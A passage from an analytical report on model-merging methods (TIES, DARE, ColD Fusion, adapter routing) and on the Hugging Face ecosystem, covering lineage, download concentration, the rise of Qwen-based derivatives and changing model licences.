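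The team tested Fisher merging on BERT models from Hugging Face that other people had trained with various settings, using five models for each of three language tasks. It beat plain averaging on all three tasks and roughly matched an ensemble of the five models. But estimating F takes about as much computation as training on the same N examples, and those examples should come from the model's training data, which someone who downloads a stranger's weights may not have.

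**TIES-Merging** needs only the weights. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method works on task vectors:

1. Trim. In each task vector τₜ, keep the k percent of entries that are largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. The result is τ̂ₜ.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight p, add up the trimmed entries across the models and take the sign of the total: γᵖ = sgn(Σₜ τ̂ₜᵖ). The direction with more total movement wins.
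3. Merge. For each weight, average only the non-zero entries whose sign matches γᵖ. This gives the merged task vector τₘ.

The new model is θ(base) + λτₘ. As an example, take two models with four weights each, and keep the two largest entries of each task vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Task vector B | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
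| Plain average | 0.2 | −0.025 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| B after trimming | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | none | + | − |
| TIES result | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

Plain averaging keeps only a quarter of A's change to weight 1 and a third of its change to weight 4, while TIES keeps both in full. But TIES discards B's change to weight 1, which was one of B's two largest. If B's skill depended on that change, the merged model may lose the skill.

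Choosing the right signs seems to matter a great deal. In one experiment with eleven language tasks, TIES averaged 66.4 percent. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the average rose to 72.0 percent, close to that model's own 73.1. Having such a model would make the merge unnecessary, but the result suggests that much of the gap between TIES and joint training comes from choosing the wrong signs.

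**DARE**, short for "drop and rescale", removes changes at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divide the surviving entries by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, about one entry in ten survives, and each survivor becomes ten times larger. An entry δ then has an expected value of

p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

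so each layer's expected output for a given input stays the same. The point of dropping entries is to leave fewer places where two models collide. If two task vectors each keep a random tenth of their entries, both have a surviving entry at the same weight only about 1 percent of the time. The developer then merges the thinned task vectors by task arithmetic, TIES or another method.

Yu and colleagues could drop 90 percent, and sometimes 99 percent, of the changes fine-tuning had made to a model's weights with little effect on the model, and larger models tolerated more dropping. A 7-billion-weight model they merged using this method, DARE, came first in its size class on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. But DARE works only when the changes are tiny. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moved each weight by less than 0.002. When developers had continued a model's pre-training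 on a large amount of new text, the changes reached about 0.03, and DARE stopped working. A community could therefore use it to merge lightly fine-tuned models, but not those that have learned the most new material.

### Merging again and again

All these methods merge once. In *ColD Fusion*, Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022) repeat the merge, so that the shared model keeps improving. Raffel was one of the authors, and the scheme resembles his imaginary CLAMP project. In each round, contributors download the current model, fine-tune it on their own data and return the weights. A central repository averages what comes back and publishes the result as the next round's starting point:

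θᵢ₊₁ = (θᵢ¹ + θᵢ² + … + θᵢᶜ) / C

where C is the number of contributors and θᵢᶜ is the model that contributor c returns in round i. The repository does no training and never sees anyone's data.

The team ran 30 rounds, starting from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model based on BERT. They simulated eight contributors per round by drawing eight datasets from a pool of 35. They then fine-tuned the final model on each dataset and compared it with RoBERTa fine-tuned in the same way:

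| Starting point for fine-tuning | Average gain over RoBERTa, in points |
|---|---|
| One-off average of fine-tuned models | 0.92 |
| Joint training on all the datasets | 1.62 |
| ColD Fusion | 2.33 |

ColD Fusion improved results on 75 percent of the datasets, and its largest loss was 1.73 points. It also helped on datasets that no simulated contributor had used. With only 100 labelled examples of a new task, the gain over RoBERTa reached 6.73 points, so the model seems to have gained some general skill from the contributors.

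This is the best evidence that a shared model could improve through many people's separate work, but the researchers ran every contributor themselves, on the same schedule and with the same training procedure. Real contributors would finish at different times, and many would start from an out-of-date version. ColD Fusion may also need more computation than joint training on the same data. When the team divided a fixed dataset among twice as many contributors, the model took about two more rounds to converge. A working platform would also have to host the models and screen out faulty or malicious contributions, which the researchers did not attempt.

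### Keeping the parts separate

Instead of merging everything into one set of weights, a developer can keep each skill in its own adapter and decide how much to use each one. If x is the input to a layer with base weights W, and the adapters add A₁, A₂ and so on, the layer's output is

Wx + g₁A₁x + g₂A₂x + …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are mixing shares. The methods differ mainly in when they set the shares. LoraHub sets them once for each new task. As Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe it, LoraHub takes a weighted average of LoRA adapters and adjusts the shares on validation data, without gradient descent. Once the shares are fixed, the developer can add the combined adapter to the base weights, and the model costs no more to run than the base.

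Later methods set the shares separately for each input. A small extra network, called a router, reads the input and might give nearly all the weight to the mathematics adapter for an equation and to the coding adapter for a bug report. Some of these methods, called mixtures of experts, route among whole blocks of the network, which are the experts. Ai2's FlexOlmo uses separate experts so that organisations can contribute without handing over their data.

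Routing avoids interference because an adapter with a share of zero has no effect, but all the adapters have to stay available. With the grid sizes from the earlier example, each adapter is 0.4 percent as large as the base weights it modifies, so a hundred adapters would add about 40 percent. Experts that are complete copies of part of the network take up far more space. The router also has to learn which inputs belong to which adapter. It usually learns this from examples of each skill, which an upload may not include. If the router picks the wrong adapter, the model may answer a medical question with one trained on film reviews.

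### How merging compares with the alternatives

If all the data is available in one place, a developer can train a single model on everything. The early comparisons clearly favoured this. Yadav and colleagues merged seven language models or eight image models and reported these average scores, in percent:

| Base model | Separate specialists | Joint training | TIES | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
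| T5-base (language) | 82.8 | 83.6 | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| T5-large (language) | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 | 59.6 |
| ViT-B/32 (images) | 90.5 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 94.2 | 93.5 | 86.0 | 79.6 |

TIES was much better than plain averaging but still 7.5 to 15.3 points behind joint training. The next question was whether the gap would close in larger models. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) studied versions of Google's PaLM language model with up to 64 billion weights. It found that the merging methods performed about equally well at the largest size, which made the choice between TIES, DARE and simpler methods look less important. *MergeBench* (2025) trained 40 specialised language models for merging and found that joint training was still stronger on the specialists' own subjects when the tasks were balanced and did not conflict.

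The picture is more mixed for recent models that write out long chains of reasoning. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FusionEval*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 separately for mathematics, programming, science, following instructions and using tools, where the model calls outside software and acts on the results. They merged the five specialists and compared the results with a model trained jointly on a random 70 percent of the data. These are some of the scores for the version with 8 billion weights, in percent:

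| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five specialists, each on its own subject | 67.9 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Joint training | 51.5 | 36.2 | 31.2 | 67.4 | 63.1 |
| Plain average | 39.8 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 34.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 68.1 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 74.5 | 31.5 |
| Distillation from the specialists | 59.8 | 42.6 | 45.5 | 80.3 | 66.9 |

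Task arithmetic beat the jointly trained model in four subjects and the specialists in three, but it lost almost all of the tool-use skill. It scored 31.5 percent on the tool-use test, barely above the 28 to 30 percent scored by specialists in other subjects, which had no training in tool use. None of the merging methods that work without further training scored above 39.1 percent. The comparison may also make merging look better than it is, because the jointly trained model had less data and was mainly meant as a starting point for distillation.

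In distillation, the jointly trained model writes answers and the relevant specialist grades them word by word. This kept the tool-use skill and gave the most balanced results. Distillation still reuses the specialists, but it takes much longer than merging and needs a supply of suitable prompts. With the smaller Qwen3 model, task arithmetic took 37 seconds and the distillation training took about ten hours.

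The choice of base model made a large difference. When Cai and colleagues repeated the merges with Meta's Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion weights, every merged model did worse than the specialists in every subject. The best one kept 57 percent of the specialists' performance on average, while several of the larger Qwen3 merges kept over 90 percent.

A community's models would also arrive one at a time. Cai and colleagues imitated this by merging each new specialist into the result of the previous merge. The final models averaged about 12 percent worse than an all-at-once merge with plain averaging, and about the same with DELLA, a relative of DARE. Adding the tool-use specialist last barely improved tool use and made the model worse at mathematics, programming and instruction following. Maintainers would probably do better to keep every contribution and redo the whole merge whenever a new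 one arrives.

#### Models that strangers uploaded

In most of these studies, researchers trained the specialists themselves, on clearly separate subjects. Hitit and colleagues instead took models from Hugging Face, twelve built on each of four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. One model evaluates offers on the television show *Shark Tank*, and others specialise in Italian, finance or web search. They merged random selections of two to twelve models and tested the results on sixteen standard benchmarks.

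On average, only 25 percent of the uploads scored higher than their own base. A model for smart-home commands doesn't need to do well on science exams, so a lower score isn't necessarily a failure, but a random upload is more likely to lower a model's general ability than to raise it. Merging with task arithmetic still improved on the base in every selection of six or more models, and merging all twelve gave an average gain of 1.02 points. TIES gained only 0.13 points. Two newer methods that rearrange the task vectors more aggressively made the models worse, one by 5.36 points.

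Hitit and colleagues suggest that the sophisticated methods depend on each model having a distinct task, which uploaded models often don't. Task arithmetic doesn't depend on this, and it stayed close to the base model. The team found almost no loss when they merged only mathematics and medical models.

They also report that task arithmetic beat the best single upload for three of the four bases. That claim is doubtful because the table behind it lists 44 percent of the single uploads as beating the "best" upload, which is impossible, so the team's baseline scores must be too low. The table does show that merging all twelve models based on the larger Llama did worse than at least two of the uploads. For the other three bases, it is unclear whether merging beats picking the best model.

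Switching to a stronger base model improves scores more than merging does. In the same tests, Qwen3 scored 55.3 percent with 4 billion weights and 58.8 percent with 8 billion. Merging twelve fine-tuned versions of the smaller model raised its score by 0.88 points, about a quarter of that difference. The larger model needs more memory and computation, so merging could still be worthwhile for someone with limited hardware. But a community that merges models built on last year's base could easily fall behind someone who just downloads a newer one.

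Companies also merge their own models, so merging does not particularly favour open communities. Hitit and colleagues mention Cohere's Command A, a language model for businesses, and IBM's Granite embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search. For Granite, IBM merged models with different training objectives to make a teacher for a smaller model. A company knows what data and settings went into each of its models and can train them with merging in mind. Volunteers can choose from many more models but usually know less about each one.

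### Choosing what to merge

The simplest way to choose a model to combine is to try every candidate. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models compatible with their own fine-tuned T5 models and found 427. For each of four language tasks, they added each candidate's task vector in turn and kept the one that did best on validation data. These hundreds of trials raised the average score only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6.

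Trying many candidates also makes it easy to pick one that was just lucky. Suppose a validation set has 500 questions and a model's true accuracy is 80 percent. Its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 1.8 points, which is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500). If 427 candidates were equally good and made their mistakes independently, the best would appear about five points better than average. Candidates that share a base model make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the developer still needs a second set of questions to check the winner.

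A developer can't avoid this testing by inspecting the weights. Cai and colleagues looked at how far each merge had moved from the base, how closely it pointed in the direction of the tool-use specialist, and how often the signs conflicted. None of these consistently predicted how well the merged model would use tools. Descriptions on the hub help narrow the search but may be incomplete, and it's hard to tell from a model's name what it has forgotten.

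The tests for a shared project also have to reflect what different users need. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) proposes letting everyone affected by a model contribute "stress tests", which are collections of examples that matter to the contributor and that the model passes or fails. For instance, a hospital could contribute scans from its own machines, and a group of Welsh speakers could contribute questions in Welsh. The maintainers could then accept only merges that pass the agreed tests, and publish the list of passes alongside the weights.

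Separate pass marks for each skill are important because an average can hide a serious loss. On the larger Qwen3 model, task arithmetic kept 96 percent of the specialists' performance on average but only 47 percent in tool use. Requiring every skill to reach at least 90 percent of the specialist's level would have ruled out every merged or distilled model in Cai and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments. Maintainers would have to decide which losses to accept, and contributors with different needs may disagree. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that merging can make a model's confidence less reliable even when its accuracy stays the same, so accuracy tests alone may miss some of the damage.

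Tests can sometimes provide a formal guarantee. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, point out that some merging methods learn very little from the data. If the developer only adjusts a few mixing shares, there is less room to fit the examples by accident, so a small dataset can support a useful limit on the error rate. In the procedure set out in an earlier version of the paper, the limit C satisfies

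kl(e ‖ C) = (K + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

Here e is the measured error rate, n is the number of examples, K measures how far the learned shares moved from equal shares, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. The function kl measures how different two error rates are. If a merge gets 10 percent of 200 examples wrong, K is 2 and δ is 5 percent, the true error rate is at most about 22 percent. The guarantee only covers new examples of the same kind, and only holds if the models being merged had not trained on those 200 examples.

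That assumption is hard to check for uploaded models. A model that saw the test questions during training will score too high, and a procedure that selects models by their scores will tend to choose it. Cai and colleagues guarded against this by deleting any training example whose text exactly matched a test question. This method misses reworded questions, and it can't be used by someone who has only the weights, because it requires the training data. One of the uploads that Hitit and colleagues merged has MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, in its title, and MedMCQA was also one of the sixteen benchmarks. The model's maker may have legitimately used only the part meant for training, but no one can tell that from the weights.

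Keeping the test questions secret would help, but someone would have to hold them, and Ramé and colleagues raised the question of a certifying authority without resolving it. The other option is to write new questions after the models are uploaded. LiveCodeBench, one of the programming tests in *FusionEval*, takes this approach by collecting recently published problems. Each new set is safe only until developers begin to train on it, so a community that relied on such tests would have to keep finding people to write them.

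## What people reuse in practice

Merging only helps a community whose members want to combine their work. Hugging Face has more than three million models, many of them derived from the same few base models. But most people who reuse a model there adapt a base model to their own purposes or make it easier to run, then publish the result separately. Others sometimes build on that result, but they rarely combine it with anyone else's.

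### Tracing who built on what

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time. They downloaded each model's metadata, a structured record of its maker, date, licence, task and popularity. They then downloaded the model cards, the documents in which makers describe their models. About two-thirds of the models had a card.

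A model's metadata can include a tag that names its parent. If someone fine-tunes a model from IBM and labels the upload properly, the tag reads "base_model:finetune:" followed by the name of IBM's model. Other tags mark adapters, quantised copies and merges. Laufer and colleagues treated each tag as a line from parent to child and joined the lines into family trees.

The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members over five generations when the team took its snapshot. IBM's base model had 18 direct children, of which 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children, and one had far more than the other. The remaining 128 models all descend from those two, so most of this family builds on a derivative rather than directly on IBM's base. The more popular fine-tune may be IBM's own work, though, because developers often release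 a raw base model together with a version trained to follow instructions, and tag the second as a fine-tune of the first.

### Many branches and few merges

Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. They excluded merges, so each model has only one parent. In 40,922 cases, or about 21 percent, the parent was itself a fine-tune, and in 10,965 cases the grandparent was too. The other 79 percent of fine-tunes came straight from a model with no recorded fine-tuning. Even the 21 percent includes models based on a developer's own instruction-following version, as may have happened with Granite.

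Some lineages ran much deeper, to nearly 40 generations, but many families were wide and shallow. These families had low structural virality, which is the average number of steps between two members of the same family. The average is just under 2 if every derivative comes directly from one base, however many derivatives there are, and it rises when people build on one another's work. The dataset also contains about 120 million pairs and 193 billion trios of fine-tunes that share a parent, which is only possible if at least one model had more than 4,800 direct fine-tunes.

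A model can have a deep lineage even if few people improved it. One person may upload each stage of their own training as a new model, and someone else may upload a copy in a different file format. The tags look much the same in either case.

Merges were "considerably more rare" than the other kinds of derivative. This rarity is the most direct evidence on pooling, because a merge is the only point in the record where separate branches rejoin. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging became popular enough, nearly all the models on the site could belong to a single connected family.

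The team also found signs that many people make similar changes. They compared the words in the models' metadata, giving more weight to unusual terms, and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes should leave each fine-tune closer to its parent than to its siblings. Instead, fine-tuners tend to move towards English, looser licences and shorter documentation. Averaging works best when models make different mistakes, so a thousand similar fine-tunes might add little to a merge. But the study did not compare the models' weights, which can be quite different even when the descriptions are the same.

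The model trees leave out any relationship that nobody tagged. They also treat different sizes of the same model as separate families, because each size has its own base. Totals depend heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. In its Spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, or more than 200,000 when including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags.

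The trees would also miss improvements that return to a base model in other ways. If an engineer at Alibaba studied a popular fine-tune and used its training data for the next Qwen, no tag would record it. That may well happen, but Alibaba would still decide what to include, whereas Raffel wanted contributors to send their changes to a shared project.

Other evidence also suggests that joint work is unusual. Ye and Zhou found that nearly all contributors to a model belonged to the publishing organisation or to Hugging Face's staff. In *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues (2024) classified 455 discussions on Hugging Face's forum from 2020 to 2023 by the problems people had and the benefits they got from the community. Expert advice made up 51 percent of the benefits, working together to solve a problem 27 percent, and invitations to collaborate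 only 3 percent.

The problems people raised on the forum were mostly about getting a model to work. Understanding and using models came first, followed by training, then memory and performance. People helped one another, but usually so that each could finish their own project. The discussions end in June 2023, before some of the main merging methods appeared, so they can't show whether those methods changed anything.

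### Adapters, quantised copies and the people who make them

The count of 191,072 covers only fine-tunes, and evidence about the other types is less direct. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. People commonly make adapters for it that add a particular drawing style or a person's face. Adapters and quantised copies were far less likely than fine-tunes to have children.

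Quantised copies often get more downloads than the originals. In late 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads for a recent DeepSeek model and 1.38 million for a quantised copy from a research group in Austria. A language model called flint had 14,000, while someone else's quantised copy of it had 178,000. In both cases the copy had about twelve times as many downloads. The original DeepSeek model has hundreds of billions of weights, so few people could run it at home without quantising it.

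Many of these copies use GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report, the number of models labelled GGUF grew by 464 percent in the first seven months of 2026, while the total number of models grew by 21.5 percent. Few big developers publish GGUF versions themselves, so volunteers make most of them. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month.

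Independent developers do much of this work, and their share of downloads has grown. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al.) covers weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. According to Hugging Face's summary, companies' share of downloads fell from around 70 percent before 2022 to about 37 percent in 2025, while unaffiliated developers' share rose from 17 to 39 percent and at times exceeded half. Hugging Face adds that individuals and small groups mostly quantised, adapted and redistributed other people's base models.

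The 39 percent covers models of all ages. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the same research that covers only popular new models and attributes 13.9 percent of downloads to individual users. The table lists international and online groups separately, at 7.2 percent. Independent developers therefore seem to account for a smaller share of downloads among models that attract attention at launch than across the site as a whole.

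One of these intermediaries, Unsloth, has become a starting point for others. It is a community account that publishes quantised copies of other developers' models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Constellation Research quotes the Summer report's ranking of base models by number of derivatives, in which Unsloth came third, behind Qwen (151,448) and Google (82,506) and ahead of Meta, whose total works out at about 58,000. Qwen's first place is consistent with *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which found that Chinese base models have held the lead since the summer of 2025.

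Unsloth's models are probably the best example of derivatives that many other people build on. But someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's version of Qwen is essentially fine-tuning Qwen, because Unsloth has mainly changed how the weights are stored, not what the model can do. This work is useful, but it doesn't pool different people's training, which is what Ramé and colleagues hoped for.

### How little of it gets used

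*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), published on 30 November, contains the site's newest figures. A Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), gives the totals as more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are small applications that run on the site. Taraghi and colleagues had counted 371,000 models in October 2023. People and programs added about 2 million repositories, or project pages, in the first ten months of 2026. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives.

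In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网. An agent can easily upload every version of an experiment, so a rising number of uploads doesn't necessarily mean that more people are contributing.

Downloads are extremely concentrated. In the Spring report, the top 200 models, about 0.01 percent of all models, accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads. In the Summer report, 1.5 percent of models accounted for 99.2 percent. That 1.5 percent still includes about 44,000 models with substantial use, far more than any company offers. The other nearly 3 million models share less than 1 percent of downloads.

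The Spring report says that about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The Summer report puts that share much higher, at 85.6 percent, according to both 华尔街见闻 and theCUBE Research.

Growth in the number of models can't explain the difference. Hugging Face had a little over 2 million models in 2025 and 2.96 million by the end of July 2026. If half of the first 2 million had fewer than 200 downloads, and so did all 960,000 added later, the share would be 66 percent. It could not be higher, because a model's lifetime total never falls. The two reports must have counted different sets of models or defined downloads differently. For instance, the Spring figure might leave out models that nobody had downloaded. The safest conclusion is that at least half of the models have had very little use.

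A model with few downloads could still work well in a merge, but someone would have to find it among 3 million others. People often choose models by popularity, but download counts are little help in judging models with a few dozen downloads each, and Hitit and colleagues' results suggest that choosing at random wouldn't work well either.

The most downloaded models are also small. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of lifetime downloads among models of known size, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. Hugging Face reports that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users have moved to very large models, and the rest still use models that fit on an ordinary laptop.

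These small models often do a single job inside a larger program. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model on the site was a classifier that detects explicit images. By July 2026 it was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare their meanings. Its makers fine-tuned it from a cut-down version of a Microsoft language model.

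### What a download count measures

A download count records requests for a model's files, and one person can make many requests. An automatic test that fetches a fresh copy of a model 20 times a day adds 7,300 downloads a year, even if nobody looks at the results. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts, especially for small models.

Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten accounted for 24.8 percent of the group's downloads, and the top 100 for 53.4 percent. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1 percent. Friedman warns that the counts measure only how often software retrieves files, so spending on computing power is not necessarily concentrated in the same way. The concentration of downloads may also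 partly reflect how people write software.

Download counts barely capture other kinds of use. A company can download a model once and then serve it to a million customers. The counts also leave out people who use an open-weight model through a hosted service, copy the weights from a colleague's drive, or get them from another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Models that organisations fine-tune and keep to themselves are missing from both the download figures and the family trees, so there could be a good deal of merging that outsiders can't see.

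Downloads can also be credited to the wrong model. When someone downloads a quantised copy of Qwen, the download counts towards the copy, although Alibaba did nearly all of the training. This overstates independent developers' importance as creators, but it reflects their importance as distributors quite accurately, since users chose their version over the original.

Download totals from different sources are hard to compare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads over five years, while 华尔街见闻 reports 1.55 billion for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in the first seven months of 2026. Growth in use of the site is probably too small to explain the gap, so the two totals probably follow different counting rules.

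### How long interest lasts

Interest in a new model usually peaks almost immediately after release. Hugging Face, citing *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* by Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), says engagement lasts about six weeks on average. Developers who release updates often, as DeepSeek does, keep people's attention longer.

None of the 25 most downloaded models in the first seven months of 2026 came out that year, according to 华尔街见闻, and 13 of them dated from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 most liked models. Kimi K3, a very large language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had about 60 downloads for every like, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 300,000. People tend to like a model when it is in the news, but programs that depend on a model keep downloading it for years, often because nobody has a reason to replace it.

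A shared project would need people to keep working on the same model, and neither pattern provides that. The old models have plenty of users, but most want the model to stay as it is because a change could break their software. People who want to experiment use the new ones, but only for a short time. ColD Fusion took 30 rounds of fine-tuning and averaging. To fit them into six weeks, contributors would have to download the model, train it and return it every 34 hours.

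Interest in a model family lasts longer than interest in any one version. People added between 180 and 210 new derivatives of Qwen every day in the first seven months of 2026, and the report that Constellation Research quotes takes this as a sign that individual launches were not the only cause. But the derivatives are based on many different versions and sizes of Qwen, so ordinary merging couldn't combine them all.

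## Centralisation and money: who controls the starting point

Many people have contributed to Qwen's more than 170,000 derivatives, but every derivative starts from weights that one company trained. Ramé and colleagues hoped that shared weights would make AI less centralised. Whether they do depends on whether we mean training the base model, adapting it, hosting the files, or making the chips that the other three need.

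| Layer | What it takes | What sharing weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base | Millions of dollars of computing, a huge dataset and a specialist team | Very little, since a few companies still do nearly all of it |
| Adapting the base | The weights, some data and often a single chip | A great deal, since nobody has to ask the developer for access |
| Hosting the files | Storage and fast connections for very large downloads | The files move from the developer's servers to a hub, usually the same one |
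| Supplying chips | Advanced designs and factories | Nothing directly |

### Whose bases people build on

Downloads suggest that control has spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell as image generators, and later Chinese language models, drew in new developers. The researchers count at most one download per user per day. The shares below also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because software makes many of those downloads automatically.

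| Who uploaded the model | Share of downloads since June 2020 (%) | Share for models from August 2024 to August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7 | 33.8 |
| International and online groups | 11.3 | 23.8 |
| United States organisations | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| Chinese organisations | 6.3 | 17.1 |

These download figures are grouped by the account that uploaded the file. The most downloaded account in the final year was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers. It had 16.4 percent of downloads, while Qwen's own account had 4.6 percent.

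The same study shows that downloads are probably less concentrated than Hugging Face's Spring report implied. The report attributed 49.6 percent of downloads to the top 200 models. In the study, 49.6 percent is the combined share of the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks.

Qwen's share of new derivatives of well-known language models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, when Meta's was 11 percent. These figures come from Lambert and Brand, who tracked about 1,500 such models and the derivatives that name one of them as a parent. They excluded copies converted for personal computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads.

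Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many tiny firms. Qwen and Meta alone contribute 0.69² + 0.11², or about 0.49, and the smaller developers can add only about 0.02. The total is roughly that of a market split equally between two firms. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. February 2026 may have been an unusual month, since Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40 percent or more from May 2025 onwards, which contributes at least 0.16 by itself.

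The leading source of base models has changed quickly. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, were the base for 58 percent of new derivatives in January 2024. Meta reached 44 percent that August, and Qwen then overtook it. Switching bases is easy for a new project but hard for a community with years of fine-tuned models, because ordinary merging requires models to share a base.

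Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones as the most common base for new South Korean language models. Choi Sung-jin (최성진), a professor at Hanyang University, studied 1,845 generative language models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea released the study on 16 October. According to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, 49.3 percent of the models had a Chinese base, up from 1.2 percent in 2023, 7.2 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. American bases accounted for 35.9 percent and South Korean ones for 14.9 percent. The American share had been 79.5 percent in 2023, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.

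Qwen was the base for 864 of the models, or 46.8 percent, so about 95 percent of the models with a Chinese base depended on a single company. The headline of Lee (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, describes these uploads as services, but Choi counted models on a website, and many may be experiments that no customer uses.

Choi also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized South Korean companies, and none reported using a Chinese AI service. Some may use products built on Qwen without knowing it, or may not think of downloaded weights as a service.

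American developers also build on Chinese models. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's coverage of Hugging Face's Summer report.

### What a developer can take back

Someone who has downloaded a model under a permissive licence is in a fairly strong position, because the developer can't delete the copy. Under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, the developer also can't withdraw permission from users who follow the licence terms. But the developer decides whether to release another model, and on what terms.

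Those terms have recently become stricter for some large customers. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model if the company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. The previous model, K2, did not have this condition. In August, Alibaba added a revenue condition to its largest Qwen 3.8 models. It applies both to companies that sell access to the model and to those that sell AI assistants for coding or office work.

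Other developers exclude whole countries. On 5 November, Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Base under a licence that excludes South Korea, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The restriction covers derivatives and the text they generate, so a developer in Germany could not use a fine-tuned version made elsewhere. MiniMax excluded the same places and the United States from the licence for an image generator. The company said it can apply safeguards when it runs a model itself, but can't ensure that independent developers comply with each country's rules.

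Licences haven't all changed in the same direction. Tencent left South Korea out of the licence for a preview of its Hy3 model in April, then released the finished version under Apache 2.0 in July. Baidu used Apache 2.0 for another version of Ernie 5.5 in late November. In August, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), more than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights had fairly permissive licences. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association told 김 that the main difficulty is unpredictability, since one company's terms can change from model to model within weeks. Kim advises developers to check the licence of every version, even when the name is the same.

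*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) can be used to estimate what a community would lose if releases stopped. It counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but was 93 days behind. Because an unchanged model falls a day further behind every day, users of K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind after another year if nobody released a better open-weight model. Volunteers could keep improving it, but the gains that Hitit and colleagues measured from merging were far too small to make up for missing a new generation of base models.

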